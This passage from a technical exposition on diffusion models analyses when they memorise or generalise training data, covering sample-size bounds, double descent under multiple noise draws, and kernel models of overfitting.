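The linear model fails because it gets the unseen directions wrong, and a more flexible network might do better. Farghly and colleagues therefore also prove that no network, whatever its architecture, can come very close to both the empirical score and the population score unless the training set is exponentially large in the dimension of the data. However, "very close" is a strict condition, and the explicit formula for the sample size gives no useful bound for ordinary images.

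### A bound at one noise level

For a score function s, let the training error be its average squared distance from the empirical score at noised training examples. Let the test error be its average squared distance from the population score at noised new examples. Farghly and colleagues compare both with a third quantity, the relative Fisher information:

F_t = average over noised training examples of ‖empirical score − population score‖²

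F_t doesn't involve s. It measures how far apart the two targets are, and it limits how well any single function can match both.

1. At any point, the gap between the two scores is (empirical score − s) + (s − population score). Since ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², the squared gap is at most twice the sum of the two squared distances.
2. Average this over the noised training examples. The left side becomes F_t, and the first term on the right becomes twice the training error.
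3. The other term compares s with the population score at training examples. Average it over all the training sets that chance could have produced. A randomly drawn training example has the same distribution as a new one, so this term becomes twice the test error.

The result is

average of (training error + test error) ≥ ½ × average of F_t

If the data have a reasonably smooth density, F_t grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. Near a training example the empirical score is about −z/σ_t, whose squared length is about d/σ_t², while the population score stays moderate. For standard Gaussian data in high dimension, F_t is about dα_t²/σ_t², which is 4.5 per dimension at t = 0.1 and 50 at t = 0.01.

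### Why this does not yet cover trained networks

The third step works only if s doesn't depend on the training set, but a trained network does. At a single low noise level, the bound can fail for a network trained on that data.

In high dimension, Gaussian noise has almost constant length, so the noised copies of x_i lie in a thin shell of radius σ_t√d around α_t x_i. At low noise the shells are small and far apart, and a noised copy of a new example almost never lands in one. A network could therefore match the empirical score inside the shells and the population score everywhere else, and its training and test errors would both be close to zero.

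Large networks seem to do something like the first half of this. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of a pretrained image model on ImageNet. Larger models were closer to the empirical score inside the shells and further from it outside. The experiment can't show whether larger models were also closer to the population score outside the shells, because nobody knows the population score of photographs.

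### Adding up all noise levels

The trick fails when all the noise levels are considered together. As the noise rises, the shells grow until they cover the region where noised new examples lie, and there the network cannot treat noised training examples and noised new examples differently.

The total error is the score error integrated with equal weight over every noise level, from the cut-off t_min, where generation stops, up to pure noise. Theorists call this the ELBO weighting, after the evidence lower bound. It is convenient because the total test error, plus a small term for starting from pure noise, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the noised data and the generated samples. Total errors are therefore in nats.

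The main theorem of Farghly and colleagues concerns a trained network whose total training error and total test error are both at most 1/32, on average over training sets. If t_min is small enough and d is large enough, then

n ≥ (8√d σ_min)^(−d′/2)

Here σ_min is the standard deviation of the noise at the cut-off, and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The same bound holds if the condition on the test error is replaced by the condition that the samples are within 1/32 nat of the noised data. It holds for any architecture and training method.

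Let P(r) be the probability that two independent examples lie within distance r of each other. The intrinsic dimension d′ is the exponent for which P(r) shrinks like r^(d′) as r goes to zero. (The paper uses a lower limit of log P(r)/log r, known as the lower Rényi dimension.) For data spread along a curve, halving r halves P(r), so d′ is 1. For data spread over a smooth k-dimensional surface, d′ is k, however many pixels each example has.

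The proof shows that a network meeting both conditions would have to generate samples close to two distributions that are themselves far apart.

1. A total training error of 1/32 puts the network's samples within 1/16 nat of the noised training set, allowing another 1/32 for starting from pure noise. The test error does the same for the noised true distribution.
2. A KL divergence of 1/16 limits the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, to about 0.18. The noised training set and the noised true distribution can therefore differ by at most about 0.35.
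3. Consider the event that a point lands within σ_min(√d + 2) of some scaled training example. At least three quarters of noised training examples do.
4. Apart from a chance of at most a quarter, a noised new example lands there only if its clean version lies within about r = 2σ_min(√d + 2) of a training example. The probability of that is at most nP(r).
5. For the two distributions to agree to within 0.35, nP(r) has to be at least about 0.2.

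So n must be at least 0.2/P(r), which grows like r^(−d′). The theorem uses a larger radius, 8√d σ_min, and half the exponent to absorb the constants.

The theorem also allows other weightings, as long as the weight never falls as the noise rises. Weighting by σ_t², as in the usual noise-prediction loss, weakens the result because a small weighted training error barely constrains the error at the lowest noise levels. For this weighting, the theorem uses the noise at a higher level instead of σ_min.

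### What the formula gives for small images

Farghly and colleagues conclude from the usual cut-offs, between 0.00001 and 0.001, that benign overfitting will not occur "in most practical settings". They base this on how fast the bound grows as t_min shrinks, which leaves out the factor 8√d. The table includes that factor for 32 by 32 pixel colour images, where d is 3,072 and 8√d is 443. The intrinsic dimension of 30 is only an illustration.

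| Cut-off t_min | σ_min | 8√d σ_min | Examples required if d′ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 19.8 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 4.4 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 2.0 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00045 | 0.20 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Whenever 8√d σ_min exceeds 1, the bound is below one example and rules out nothing. This happens at both ends of the usual range and for the schedule of Ho and colleagues, which *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* also uses and whose smallest noise has σ = 0.01. The bound is strong enough to matter only for cut-offs below about 0.0000025, so it does not justify the claim about practical settings.

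The argument behind the formula gives a much stronger bound than the closed formula, which compares the radius r in the proof with 1 instead of with the distances between images. Suppose each pixel value has variance 1, but the images vary in only 30 directions, equally in each. Two images are then typically about 78 apart. At t_min = 0.001, r is about 5, and the probability that two images lie that close is about 10⁻³⁰. Step 5 then requires about 2 × 10²⁹ examples. Real images don't vary equally in 30 directions, so this figure can't be trusted, but ordinary datasets are probably still far too small.

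If generation runs to zero noise, no sample size is enough. Without noise, the training set is n isolated points, and a new example from a continuous distribution has zero probability of coinciding with any of them. This version of the theorem doesn't apply to noise-prediction weighting, because that weight vanishes at zero noise.

### The threshold of 1/32

The bigger limitation is the condition on the errors. It allows a total of 1/32 nat across all 3,072 dimensions and all noise levels, whereas a linear model of Gaussian data fitted to 50,000 examples was about 47 nats from the truth.

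A case that none of the papers considers shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a network has learned the score of a half-and-half mixture of the noised training set and the noised true distribution. The mixture's density is everywhere at least half that of each component, so each component's KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This divergence bounds the total score error, so the total errors on the training set and on the true distribution are both at most 0.69, whatever n, d and the cut-off are.

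That is about 0.0002 nats per dimension. Judged by its average loss per pixel, this network would look like a case of benign overfitting, since it would fit the training data and predict new data almost perfectly. But its sampler would copy a training example half the time. Its score is the patched score described above, because the mixture's score is close to the empirical score inside the shells and to the population score outside them.

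So the theorem shows that the two total errors can't both be below 1/32. A network can still have a nearly minimal training loss and a small test loss, as the mixture does. This example doesn't establish whether training could find such a network, because the training loss gives almost no information about the score outside the shells.

The theorem also assumes a training loss averaged over all possible noise. If training instead uses m fixed noise draws per example, a network can fit them exactly without meeting the theorem's condition on the training error. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* places the theorem's setting at one end of a range and ordinary regression (m = 1) at the other. Standard training on CIFAR-10 uses about 2,000 draws per example, which is much nearer the theorem's end.

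### How many examples a perfect fit needs

An earlier result gives a more precise count for the empirical score itself. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) followed the sampler of a perfectly fitted model from pure noise to data. The perfect fit does no harm early on, while the empirical and population scores still agree. Below a certain noise level, which they call the collapse, the training set separates into lumps and each path moves toward one training example.

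They locate the collapse by comparing volumes. A Gaussian lump of variance σ_t² typically fills a certain volume, and n separate lumps fill n times as much. The collapse happens when the lumps are just numerous enough to fill the volume occupied by the noised population. For Gaussian data with variance β in every direction, this gives

n = (1 + α_t²β/σ_t²)^(d/2)

Biroli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for two Gaussian clusters. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and is not a rigorous proof.

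With 50,000 examples, 3,072 dimensions and β = 1, the collapse comes at t ≈ 2.5, when only 8 per cent of the image's amplitude is left. The next table shows how many examples would delay the collapse to a lower noise level. The last column applies the formula to the images that have the same total variance but vary in only 30 directions.

| Collapse at t | Examples needed, 3,072 directions | Examples needed, 30 directions |
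|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10¹² | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 10¹¹³⁹ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10²⁶¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁵⁵ |

Low-dimensional structure greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but the number is still too large to obtain in practice. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that it grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which agrees with the role of d′ in the theorem of Farghly and colleagues.

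Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction on trained U-Nets. They ran the sampler down to a given noise level, copied the partly denoised image, and continued the two copies with separate random noise. If both ended at the same training image, the path had already collapsed. The noise level at which this began to happen agreed well with the volume calculation on three datasets. They had to use only 2,000 images from ImageNet, or 200 from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, because with more images their networks couldn't represent the empirical score at low noise and the collapse didn't appear. The sample sizes in the table are therefore what a perfect fit would need to be harmless. A real network with 50,000 images can avoid the collapse by fitting imperfectly.

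### The loss gap and the size of the network

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, consider instead a network that already has the population score. Its training loss exceeds the minimum by exactly F_t. For data from well-separated clusters, they prove that this gap is at least of order d/σ_t² at low noise, unless n is exponential in d. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the network away from the population score, even when n is large but not exponential in d.

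The paper also compares how large a network each score needs. A ReLU network whose size is roughly proportional to n can approximate the empirical score, while the sufficient size for the population score of a smooth density doesn't depend on n. The theorem gives only sufficient sizes, so it doesn't prove the paper's claim that the empirical score needs a larger network. The sufficient size for the population score also grows exponentially with the dimension d. For a density with two bounded derivatives, 3,072 dimensions and an accuracy parameter of 0.1, it is about 10⁷⁶⁸, far above any realistic n. Taken literally, the bounds therefore give a smaller network for the empirical score than for the population score at image sizes.

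Their comparison of slopes is more convincing. Between training examples, the empirical score switches from pointing at one to pointing at another, more abruptly as the noise falls. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, its slope at 0 is about 9,800 when σ_t² = 0.01, while the slope of the population score is −1. Ye and colleagues prove that the maximum slope grows like 1/σ_t⁴ when the examples are far enough apart. For Gaussian data with some variance in every direction, the slope of the population score stays bounded. A network whose output can't change that steeply can't fit the empirical score at low noise, however long it trains.

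Experiments by Ye and colleagues on mixtures of eight Gaussians are consistent with this account. Copying increased with network size and decreased with more data. With the network fixed at 12 million parameters, copying fell as the dimension rose, even though the loss gap grows with dimension. The difficulty of representing the empirical score apparently outweighed the larger reduction in loss from learning it.

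Pruning a trained network reduced copying only slightly. A diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies 73.8 per cent of the time. Removing the 20 per cent of its attention heads that mattered least at low noise, then training it further, reduced this to 68.6 per cent and left the FID about the same. Removing heads at random reduced copying to 66.9 per cent but worsened the FID from 15.5 to 17.1. These small reductions suggest that the pruned network still had ample capacity to store 5,000 images.

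## Does test error fall a second time as the model grows?

In regression, test error often falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows, and it can end up below its first minimum. Diffusion models show the same peak when training gives each example a fixed set of noise draws. But with more than one draw per example, the second fall stops above the first minimum. Standard training uses so many draws that the peak would lie at model sizes nobody builds. In practice, test error therefore falls once and then rises.

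### The peak in regression

The regression example with 1,000 training examples and five strong features shows the whole curve as weak features are added to a model that starts with only the strong ones. For Gaussian inputs, fitting the label noise adds the following error on average.

| Features p | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005v |
| 500 | 1.0v |
| 900 | 9.1v |
| 1,005 | about 250v |
| 2,005 | 1.0v |
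| 10,005 | 0.12v |
| 100,005 | 0.015v |

Below p = 1,000, the model is fitted by ordinary least squares, and its error is vp/(n − p − 1). Above p = 1,000, the model is the exact fit with the shortest coefficient vector. Error falls a second time but stays above the smallest model's 0.005v, because that model has exactly the right features.

The peak in test error comes from variance. If we drew many training sets and fitted a model to each, the bias would be the gap between the true function and the average fit, and the variance would measure how widely the fits scatter around that average. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains why the scatter grows so sharply near p = n, using p equally strong features, each with variance 1.

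1. Suppose the model already fits n examples exactly, and a new one arrives with an input of squared length about p.
2. Most of that input lies in the span of the earlier inputs. Only a part of squared length about p − n lies outside it.
3. The weights can change only along the outside part, since any other change would spoil the earlier fits. Correcting an error r on the new example therefore takes a change of squared length r²/(p − n).
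4. With 1,000 features and 500 examples, that is r²/500. With 990 examples it is r²/10, and r is also larger, because the weights already contain a lot of fitted noise.

More data can therefore increase the error. If the true weights have length 1 and v is 0.01, Nakkiran's formulas give an excess error of 0.51 with 500 examples, 0.19 with 900 and 1.0 with 990. The error diverges at 1,000 examples, then drops to 0.1 with 1,100 and 0.01 with 2,000.

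Past the peak, a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so the smallest weight norm among those fits is lower. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal showed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by fitting 10,000 MNIST digits with waves of random frequency. With 10,000 waves, the model was useless as a classifier and its weight norm was at its highest. Adding more waves reduced both the norm and the test error, and the error fell below the minimum that smaller models had reached. The limit of infinitely many waves, a Gaussian kernel, beat every finite model. In an example with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the (rescaled) weight norm from 695 to 159.

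The number of outputs also matters, because each example imposes one condition per output. With n examples and K outputs, an exact fit should therefore need about nK parameters. Belkin and colleagues found the peak in test error at this point, 40,000 parameters, for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes. By the same estimate, they expected ImageNet to need about a billion parameters. However, Inception fitted nearly all of its random ImageNet labels with a small fraction of that, so nK can be far too high an estimate for deep networks.

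Mei and Montanari derived the exact test error curve for random-feature networks in regression, where the peak is at p = n. Nakkiran and colleagues then found double descent in deep networks. They proposed that the peak depends on "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost exactly. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that longer training raises this complexity just as a larger model does, so double descent can occur as either training time or model size increases. It also occurs outside neural networks. Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it side by side in an image classifier and a linear model.

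### Conflicting results for diffusion models

Farghly and colleagues concluded that test error does not fall a second time in diffusion models. Their linear network shows this most clearly. With ten dimensions per example and t = 0.1, their exact limits give a score error per dimension of 0.98 at p = 0.3n, 1.3 at p = n, 8.7 at p = 5n and 18 at p = d, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero. The error stays constant beyond p = d. The initial fall in error is barely visible here because there are too few examples to learn much.

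They also ran a nonlinear experiment, training random-feature networks on a regression problem and a diffusion problem. Test error peaked and then fell a second time in the regression problem, but in the diffusion problem it fell, rose and levelled off. But the regression problem had 100 examples in 20 dimensions and up to 400 features, well past p = n, while the diffusion problem had 20,000 examples in three dimensions, ten noise draws for each, and at most 10,000 features. Fitting those 200,000 noised points exactly would take about 200,000 features, so the widest network was twenty times too narrow to reach a peak, if there was one.

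In an image experiment closer to practice, they trained U-Nets on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps, varied the base number of channels from 2 to 128, and measured the error on 10,000 held-out images. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the channel count. At the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, the held-out error fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The narrowest networks made poor images, intermediate ones made new images, and the widest came close to copying the training set.

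Marion and Wu trained five U-Nets with between 3 million and 201 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10 and didn't find a second fall in test loss either. Larger networks started copying sooner, although they produced better images before that point. Marion and Wu do report double descent in image quality over training time, but that is a separate effect.

In *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, however, George, Veiga and Macris found both kinds of curve in a single model. They derived exact training and test errors for random-feature networks on Gaussian data, in the limit where n, d and p grow in proportion. With one noise draw per example (m = 1), the test error peaks at p = n and then falls again. With unlimited draws, the error is low while p is well below n, rises steeply around p = n and stays high. At low noise, the test error with one draw was at least a hundred times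 smaller than with unlimited draws.

More draws therefore help narrow networks and harm wide ones. George and colleagues checked the harm by starting the sampler at t = 0.1 from noised training examples and counting how often it returned to a training example. With p above n, it usually did so with 50 draws and less often with fewer. With p below n, it never did. This only tests whether a path already near a training example stays there. In a further test with U-Nets on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, copying also increased with m when the network was large for its training set.

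### The peak moves to p = nm

Urfin, Bonnaire, Biroli and Mézard reconciled these findings in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* by solving the same random-feature model for any number of draws. They fix m noise draws for each of the n examples before training, so the network has to fit nm pairs of noised input and target. The trainable layer has pd weights, and each pair imposes d conditions, one for each coordinate of the noise. The network can first fit every pair when pd = nmd, or p = nm. Belkin and colleagues' count gives the same threshold for d outputs and nm training points.

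The test error then goes through these stages as the network widens:

- Up to p = n it falls, and depends only on p.
- From p = n to p = nm it rises, and depends on the ratio p/n. The start of the rise doesn't depend on m.
- At p = nm it peaks, as the training error reaches zero.
- Beyond p = nm it falls to a plateau. For m = 1 the plateau is below the first minimum. For larger m and low noise it is above.

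With m = 1, test error starts to rise and peaks at the same point, p = n, as in regression. As m grows, the rise still starts at p = n, but the peak moves to larger p. With unlimited draws, the error keeps rising and never peaks. The U-shape that Farghly and colleagues describe is therefore the left part of a longer curve.

Under standard training, the networks in these experiments are far too small to show the rest of that curve. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 dimensions and about 2,000 draws per image, nmd is about 3 × 10¹¹. Even if the true threshold for a U-Net were a hundred times lower, it would be about 3 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest network tested.

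The formulas contain another peak, at nm = d. It corresponds to Nakkiran's peak in regression, which occurs where the number of examples passes the number of dimensions.

### Why one draw is harmless and many are not

With one noise draw per example, diffusion training at a fixed noise level is ordinary regression. The n pairs are independent, the average target at any input is the population score, and the rest of the target acts as label noise. The results from regression therefore apply, including the second fall in test error.

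With several noise draws per example, the training pairs that come from the same example are related. Among noised copies x_t of one example x_i, the target, (α_t x_i − x_t)/σ_t², has slope −1/σ_t² in x_t, which is −5.5 at t = 0.1. For standard Gaussian data, the population score is −x_t, whose slope is −1. The steeper slope is therefore correct between copies of the same example but not between different examples.

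A very wide random-feature network behaves like the kernel fits described earlier, as a linear part plus a spike around each training point. With one copy per example, the data contain no evidence of the steep slope, so the linear part gets a slope of about −1 and the spikes absorb the errors. With many copies, a spike around one copy partly covers the other copies of the same example. At t = 0.1, with the tanh activation that Urfin and colleagues use, the overlap is about a half. The spikes can then absorb what the copies of an example have in common, which is how that example differs from the others. This leaves the linear part to fit the variation among the copies, which has the steep slope.

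The table shows results from the formulas of Urfin and colleagues for an infinitely wide network, using standard Gaussian data with eight examples per dimension at t = 0.1 and no effective penalty. Bias and variance are those of the score, per dimension. The last column is the noise-prediction error on new examples. The lowest possible error is 0.82, and always guessing zero gives 1.

| Noise draws m | Average slope of the linear part | Squared bias | Variance | Error on new examples |
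|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | almost 0 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −2.7 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 16 | −4.3 | 11 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| unlimited | −5.5 | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |

With just two draws, the fitted model is already no better than guessing zero. With unlimited draws, the slope reaches −1/σ_t², as it did for the linear model in directions where the training set has no variation.

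Urfin and colleagues call overfitting benign at m = 1 because test error falls below its first minimum when it falls the second time. That is a weaker condition than coming close to the best possible error, and the test error of 0.93 is not especially close to the best possible 0.82. But this gap of 0.11 is about the gap ordinary least squares would have with eight examples per dimension, and it shrinks as the data grow. With more than one draw, extra examples per dimension reduce the variance, but the bias levels off.

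### Variance falls after the peak, but bias doesn't

In regression, both bias and variance fall once the model is past the peak. In the random-feature model with several draws, the variance also grows with p, becomes very large at p = nm and then decays. The bias falls at first, because a larger network can represent the score better, but then rises from near p = n, well before the peak, until it levels off.

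So the bias has different causes in small and large networks. A small network is biased because it can't represent the population score. A large one could represent it, but training moves it towards the empirical score, and adding capacity only lets it fit that score more closely.

Urfin and colleagues confirm this by measuring the loss on the training examples with fresh noise, which the empirical score minimizes. Beyond p = nm this loss becomes very small, even for moderate m. For small m it peaks and then falls a second time, like test error in regression. So the mechanism behind benign overfitting still works, but it only helps the model generalize to new noise on the training examples.

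They say bias and variance contribute about equally to the plateau. This seems to understate bias relative to variance for the random-feature model. In the table, which uses the same settings as one of their plots, the squared bias is already eight times the variance at m = 4.

### The same curve in U-Nets

The random-feature model is very different from an image generator, so Urfin and colleagues also trained U-Nets on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. For the size experiments, they used 512 to 8,192 images and varied the networks' width, which gave them between about 29,000 and 240 million parameters. They paired each image with m fixed noise draws and trained for 2 million steps without weight decay.

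With 2,048 images (n) and eight draws (m), the test loss at t ≈ 0.01 fell as the network grew, rose to a peak, and then fell again to a plateau above its first minimum. The peak was roughly where the number of parameters equals nmd, which is 2,048 × 8 × 1,024, or about 17 million. It moved to larger networks when n or m increased. The plateau was higher at lower noise levels, as the theory predicts, and the loss averaged over all noise levels had the same peak and plateau.

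To estimate bias and variance, they trained ten U-Nets of each size on separate sets of images. The variance again decayed after the peak, but a substantial bias remained. The true score of photographs is unknown, so their bias estimate includes a constant that doesn't depend on the network. They therefore repeated the test with small fully connected networks on a mixture of two Gaussians in 32 dimensions, whose score has a formula. With 64 examples and eight draws, the peak was near 16,000 parameters, again close to nmd, and neither bias nor variance went to zero in the largest networks.

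The U-Nets don't match the theory exactly. The height of their peak depends on n, and the bias has a peak of its own, neither of which happens in the random-feature model. Urfin and colleagues also don't expect the nmd rule to hold in general. A convolutional network reuses the same weights across the image, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how many separate conditions it can meet, and the targets for copies of one image are strongly related.

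The peak in test error appears only after long enough training, and it moves towards narrower networks as training continues. This is consistent with the idea that width and training time both contribute to a single effective complexity. For the widest networks, the test loss can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. In supervised learning the second fall lasts, so training longer keeps helping. Urfin and colleagues note that in diffusion models, any sufficiently large network eventually moves back towards copying its training data.

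This evidence has clear limits. The U-Net results come from one dataset of small grey images. The size experiments used at most a few thousand images, and the networks were much smaller than the best current ones. The analytical results assume Gaussian data and a separate network for each noise level. They also rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but has given exact answers in similar problems.

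The fixed draws are the most important simplification, since real training uses fresh noise at every step. Urfin and colleagues treat the number of passes through the data as m, which is a reasonable rough guide. But experiments with fresh noise by Farghly and colleagues, and by Marion and Wu, haven't shown a peak in test loss as the network grows. The rise that starts near p = n is better supported, since it appears with fixed draws, in the limit of unlimited draws and in ordinary U-Net training.

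### Large models do best when something holds them back

Larger diffusion models can still be better if they are well regularized. In regression, a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the double descent peak, and Urfin and colleagues show that it does the same in their random-feature diffusion model. With the best penalty for each width, the test error falls steadily as p grows, and the infinitely wide model is best.

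The best penalty depends on the noise level. At high noise, it is zero and a wider network is always better, as in benign overfitting. At low noise, the best network without a penalty is infinitely wide when m = 1 but has fewer than n features when m > 1. The penalty changes which width is best because it stops a wide network from fitting the steep slopes around individual examples.

In the U-Nets, early stopping has the same effect as the penalty. Urfin and colleagues kept each network at the training step where its test loss was lowest. The test loss of these stopped networks fell steadily with the number of parameters, without a peak, and the large ones had lower test loss than every small network trained to the end. Similarly, in Farghly and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep, test error at the best stopping time didn't grow with width.

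Extra noise draws per image make a large network worse on new images if training runs to the end, but they help if training stops at the best moment. For U-Nets trained on 16,384 faces, the lowest test loss kept improving until m, the number of draws per image, reached about 16. FID, a measure of image quality, also improved quickly with m before levelling off. In a smaller experiment, a single draw per image gave visibly the blurriest samples, with an FID of about 100. Engineers are therefore right to draw fresh noise throughout training, even though unlimited draws give the worst plateau.

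FID didn't follow the test loss everywhere. Among the early-stopped networks, FID still rose and fell again as the networks grew. The rise began at a network of about 1.8 million parameters. That network's FID was still improving when training ended, long after its test loss had reached its minimum. Throughout training, fewer than one in a thousand of its samples were copies. Urfin and colleagues suspect that stopping each network at its best FID would remove the bump, but they haven't tested this.

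## Is overfitting a diffusion model the same as copying its training data?

Overfitting and copying are separate failures, and a diffusion model can have either without the other. One of the U-Nets in the last section trained far beyond its lowest test loss and still hardly ever copied. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues explain how this can happen, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They separate three outcomes:

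- overfitting, where the training loss goes to almost zero;
- memorisation, where the samples collapse onto training examples;
- failure to generalise, where the learned distribution is far from the true one.

A perfect fit leads to all three. In 2023, Yoon, Choi and colleagues concluded in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive. Even if they are right, a model can do neither, as the solvable model does for most of its training.

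Copying can also happen without overfitting. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that memorise only part of their training data. Their losses on training and new images are both large and nearly equal, but every image they generate is a copy of a training image. A model that had stored 100 of 50,000 training images would have as high a loss on the other 49,900 as on new images.

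### Bumps in place of spikes

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues study a kernel predictor of El Karoui's type, K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d). They fit a separate predictor at each noise level by gradient descent from zero, with the loss averaged over all noise. The data have mean zero and satisfy a technical condition that rules out heavy tails, and n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Unlike the linear score model, this predictor can represent the empirical score, so it can copy its training data.

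Diffusion training replaces the n input points of regression with n clouds of noised copies, one per example. If the data have an average variance of 1 per coordinate, two noised copies of the same example have a similarity of about α_t², while noised copies of different examples have a similarity near zero. The curved part of the kernel is therefore nearly constant within each cloud and negligible between clouds. So at a noised copy of x_i, the model's noise prediction is a linear function of x_t plus a constant vector b_i, which is added throughout the cloud around x_i and vanishes elsewhere.

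One such combination of a linear part and bumps fits the training data almost perfectly. The linear part divides the input by σ_t, which gives z + α_t x_i/σ_t, and the bump subtracts α_t x_i/σ_t. The bumps resemble the harmless spikes in regression because each one corrects the smooth part's error at a training example, and new inputs almost never land on one.

The smooth part, however, behaves differently in regression and diffusion. In regression, many combinations of smooth part and spikes fit the labels exactly, and the one with the smallest norm has a sensible ridge fit as its smooth part. In diffusion, a bump that is constant over a cloud of noisy copies can't match the noise, which varies from copy to copy. The linear part has to match it instead, which requires a slope of 1/σ_t. At a new input the model therefore predicts x_t/σ_t, as if the whole input were noise. Its score is −x_t/σ_t²,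 which doesn't depend on the data.

The model loses the data's covariance because the bumps make it unnecessary for the fit. Without the bumps, a linear function can't separate α_t x_i from σ_t z, so it has to balance the two in each direction according to their variances there. The covariance affects the fit only through this balance.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues derive a formula for this, using ridge regression with penalty κ. In a direction where the training examples have variance λ, the slope of the fitted score is

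−1 / (σ_t² + κ + α_t² λ · κ/(κ + c)), with c = (d/n)(h(α_t²) − α_t²)

The number c measures the kernel's curvature, with h scaled so that h(0) = 0 and h′(0) = 1. In regression, the curvature adds to the penalty, which protects the fit. In the diffusion model, it multiplies the sample variance by κ/(κ + c), which goes to zero as κ does. Training for a time τ (the step size times the number of steps) acts roughly like a penalty of d/τ, so long training drives the covariance toward zero.

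The table shows this for c = 0.1 and t = 0.1, in a direction where training examples and new data both have variance 1. The correct slope is −1, and the lowest possible noise-prediction error on new examples is 0.82.

| Training time τ | Share of the variance kept | Slope of the score | Error on training examples | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.91 | −0.52 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 4d | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
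| 10d | 0.50 | −1.4 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100d | 0.09 | −3.8 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 1,000d | 0.01 | −5.3 | 0.003 | 4.1 |

The model reaches the correct slope at about 4d and then overshoots. With a linear kernel, c is zero and the covariance remains, so the worst errors occur in the directions where the training set doesn't vary. With a curved kernel, the model ends up with the pure-noise slope in every direction, and it overfits sooner when the curvature is stronger.

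### Three phases of training

The kernel model goes through three phases over a full training run. The errors below are noise-prediction errors on new examples, for standard Gaussian data.

| Phase | Training time | Score at a new input | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising | of order d | linear, based on the sample covariance | at least 0.14 | at least 0.82 |
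| Overfitting | from slightly longer to at least d⁵ | −x_t/σ_t² | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| Copying | longer than any power of d | points to the nearest training example | 0.31 | 9.0 |

In the generalising phase, the model learns strong directions before weak ones. The bumps take time of order n to form, so more examples per dimension leave more time to stop training before they form.

In the overfitting phase, the training loss shrinks roughly like d/τ while the error on new examples stays flat. How much overfitting hurts the model depends on the noise level. At t = 1, the error is 0.16, close to the best possible, so overfitting is benign. Below about t = 0.35, the model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

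In the copying phase, the error is double that of the overfitted model. The overfitted model predicts zero for the clean example, so its error comes from missing the right example. The copying model predicts a training example that is about the same length as the right one and nearly perpendicular to it, which adds a second error of the same size. To prove that the error settles at this value, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues restrict the model's predictions to a bounded region containing the scaled training examples. Without this restriction, the error on new examples can grow indefinitely.

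### What the overfitted model generates

A sampling path that follows only the linear part of the score is Gaussian and spreads over all d dimensions. Its similarity to every training example stays around 1/√d, while the bumps act only at similarities near α_t², so adding them to the score hardly changes the path. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times below about d^(7/6), which covers only the beginning of the overfitting phase, and expect it to hold for the rest.

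The samples therefore follow a Gaussian distribution. Its covariance depends on the true covariance, n/d, the kernel's curvature and the times at which training and sampling stop. Such a model trained on faces could reproduce only the correlations between pixels, so it couldn't generate a face. This corresponds to supervised kernels being limited to linear functions.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues say that a form of benign overfitting remains possible in generation because the sampler avoids the bumps. But the sampler still follows the smooth part, which has lost the covariance. If training reaches the overfitting plateau at every noise level, the score is −x_t/σ_t² throughout, which is the correct score for a dataset in which every example equals the mean. The sampler therefore ends at the mean, plus a little leftover noise. For photographs, it would produce the same grey image every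 time, which is useless even though it doesn't copy any training example. Overfitting is harmless to the samples only if it is confined to high noise levels.

Even a low test loss is only an approximate guide to sample quality. In a numerical experiment with 720 dimensions and 800 examples, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared three rules for how long to train at each noise level. One rule minimised the test loss at every level, but when the sampler stopped early, another rule with a higher test loss gave a slightly smaller KL divergence from the true distribution.

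### Two groups of eigenvalues

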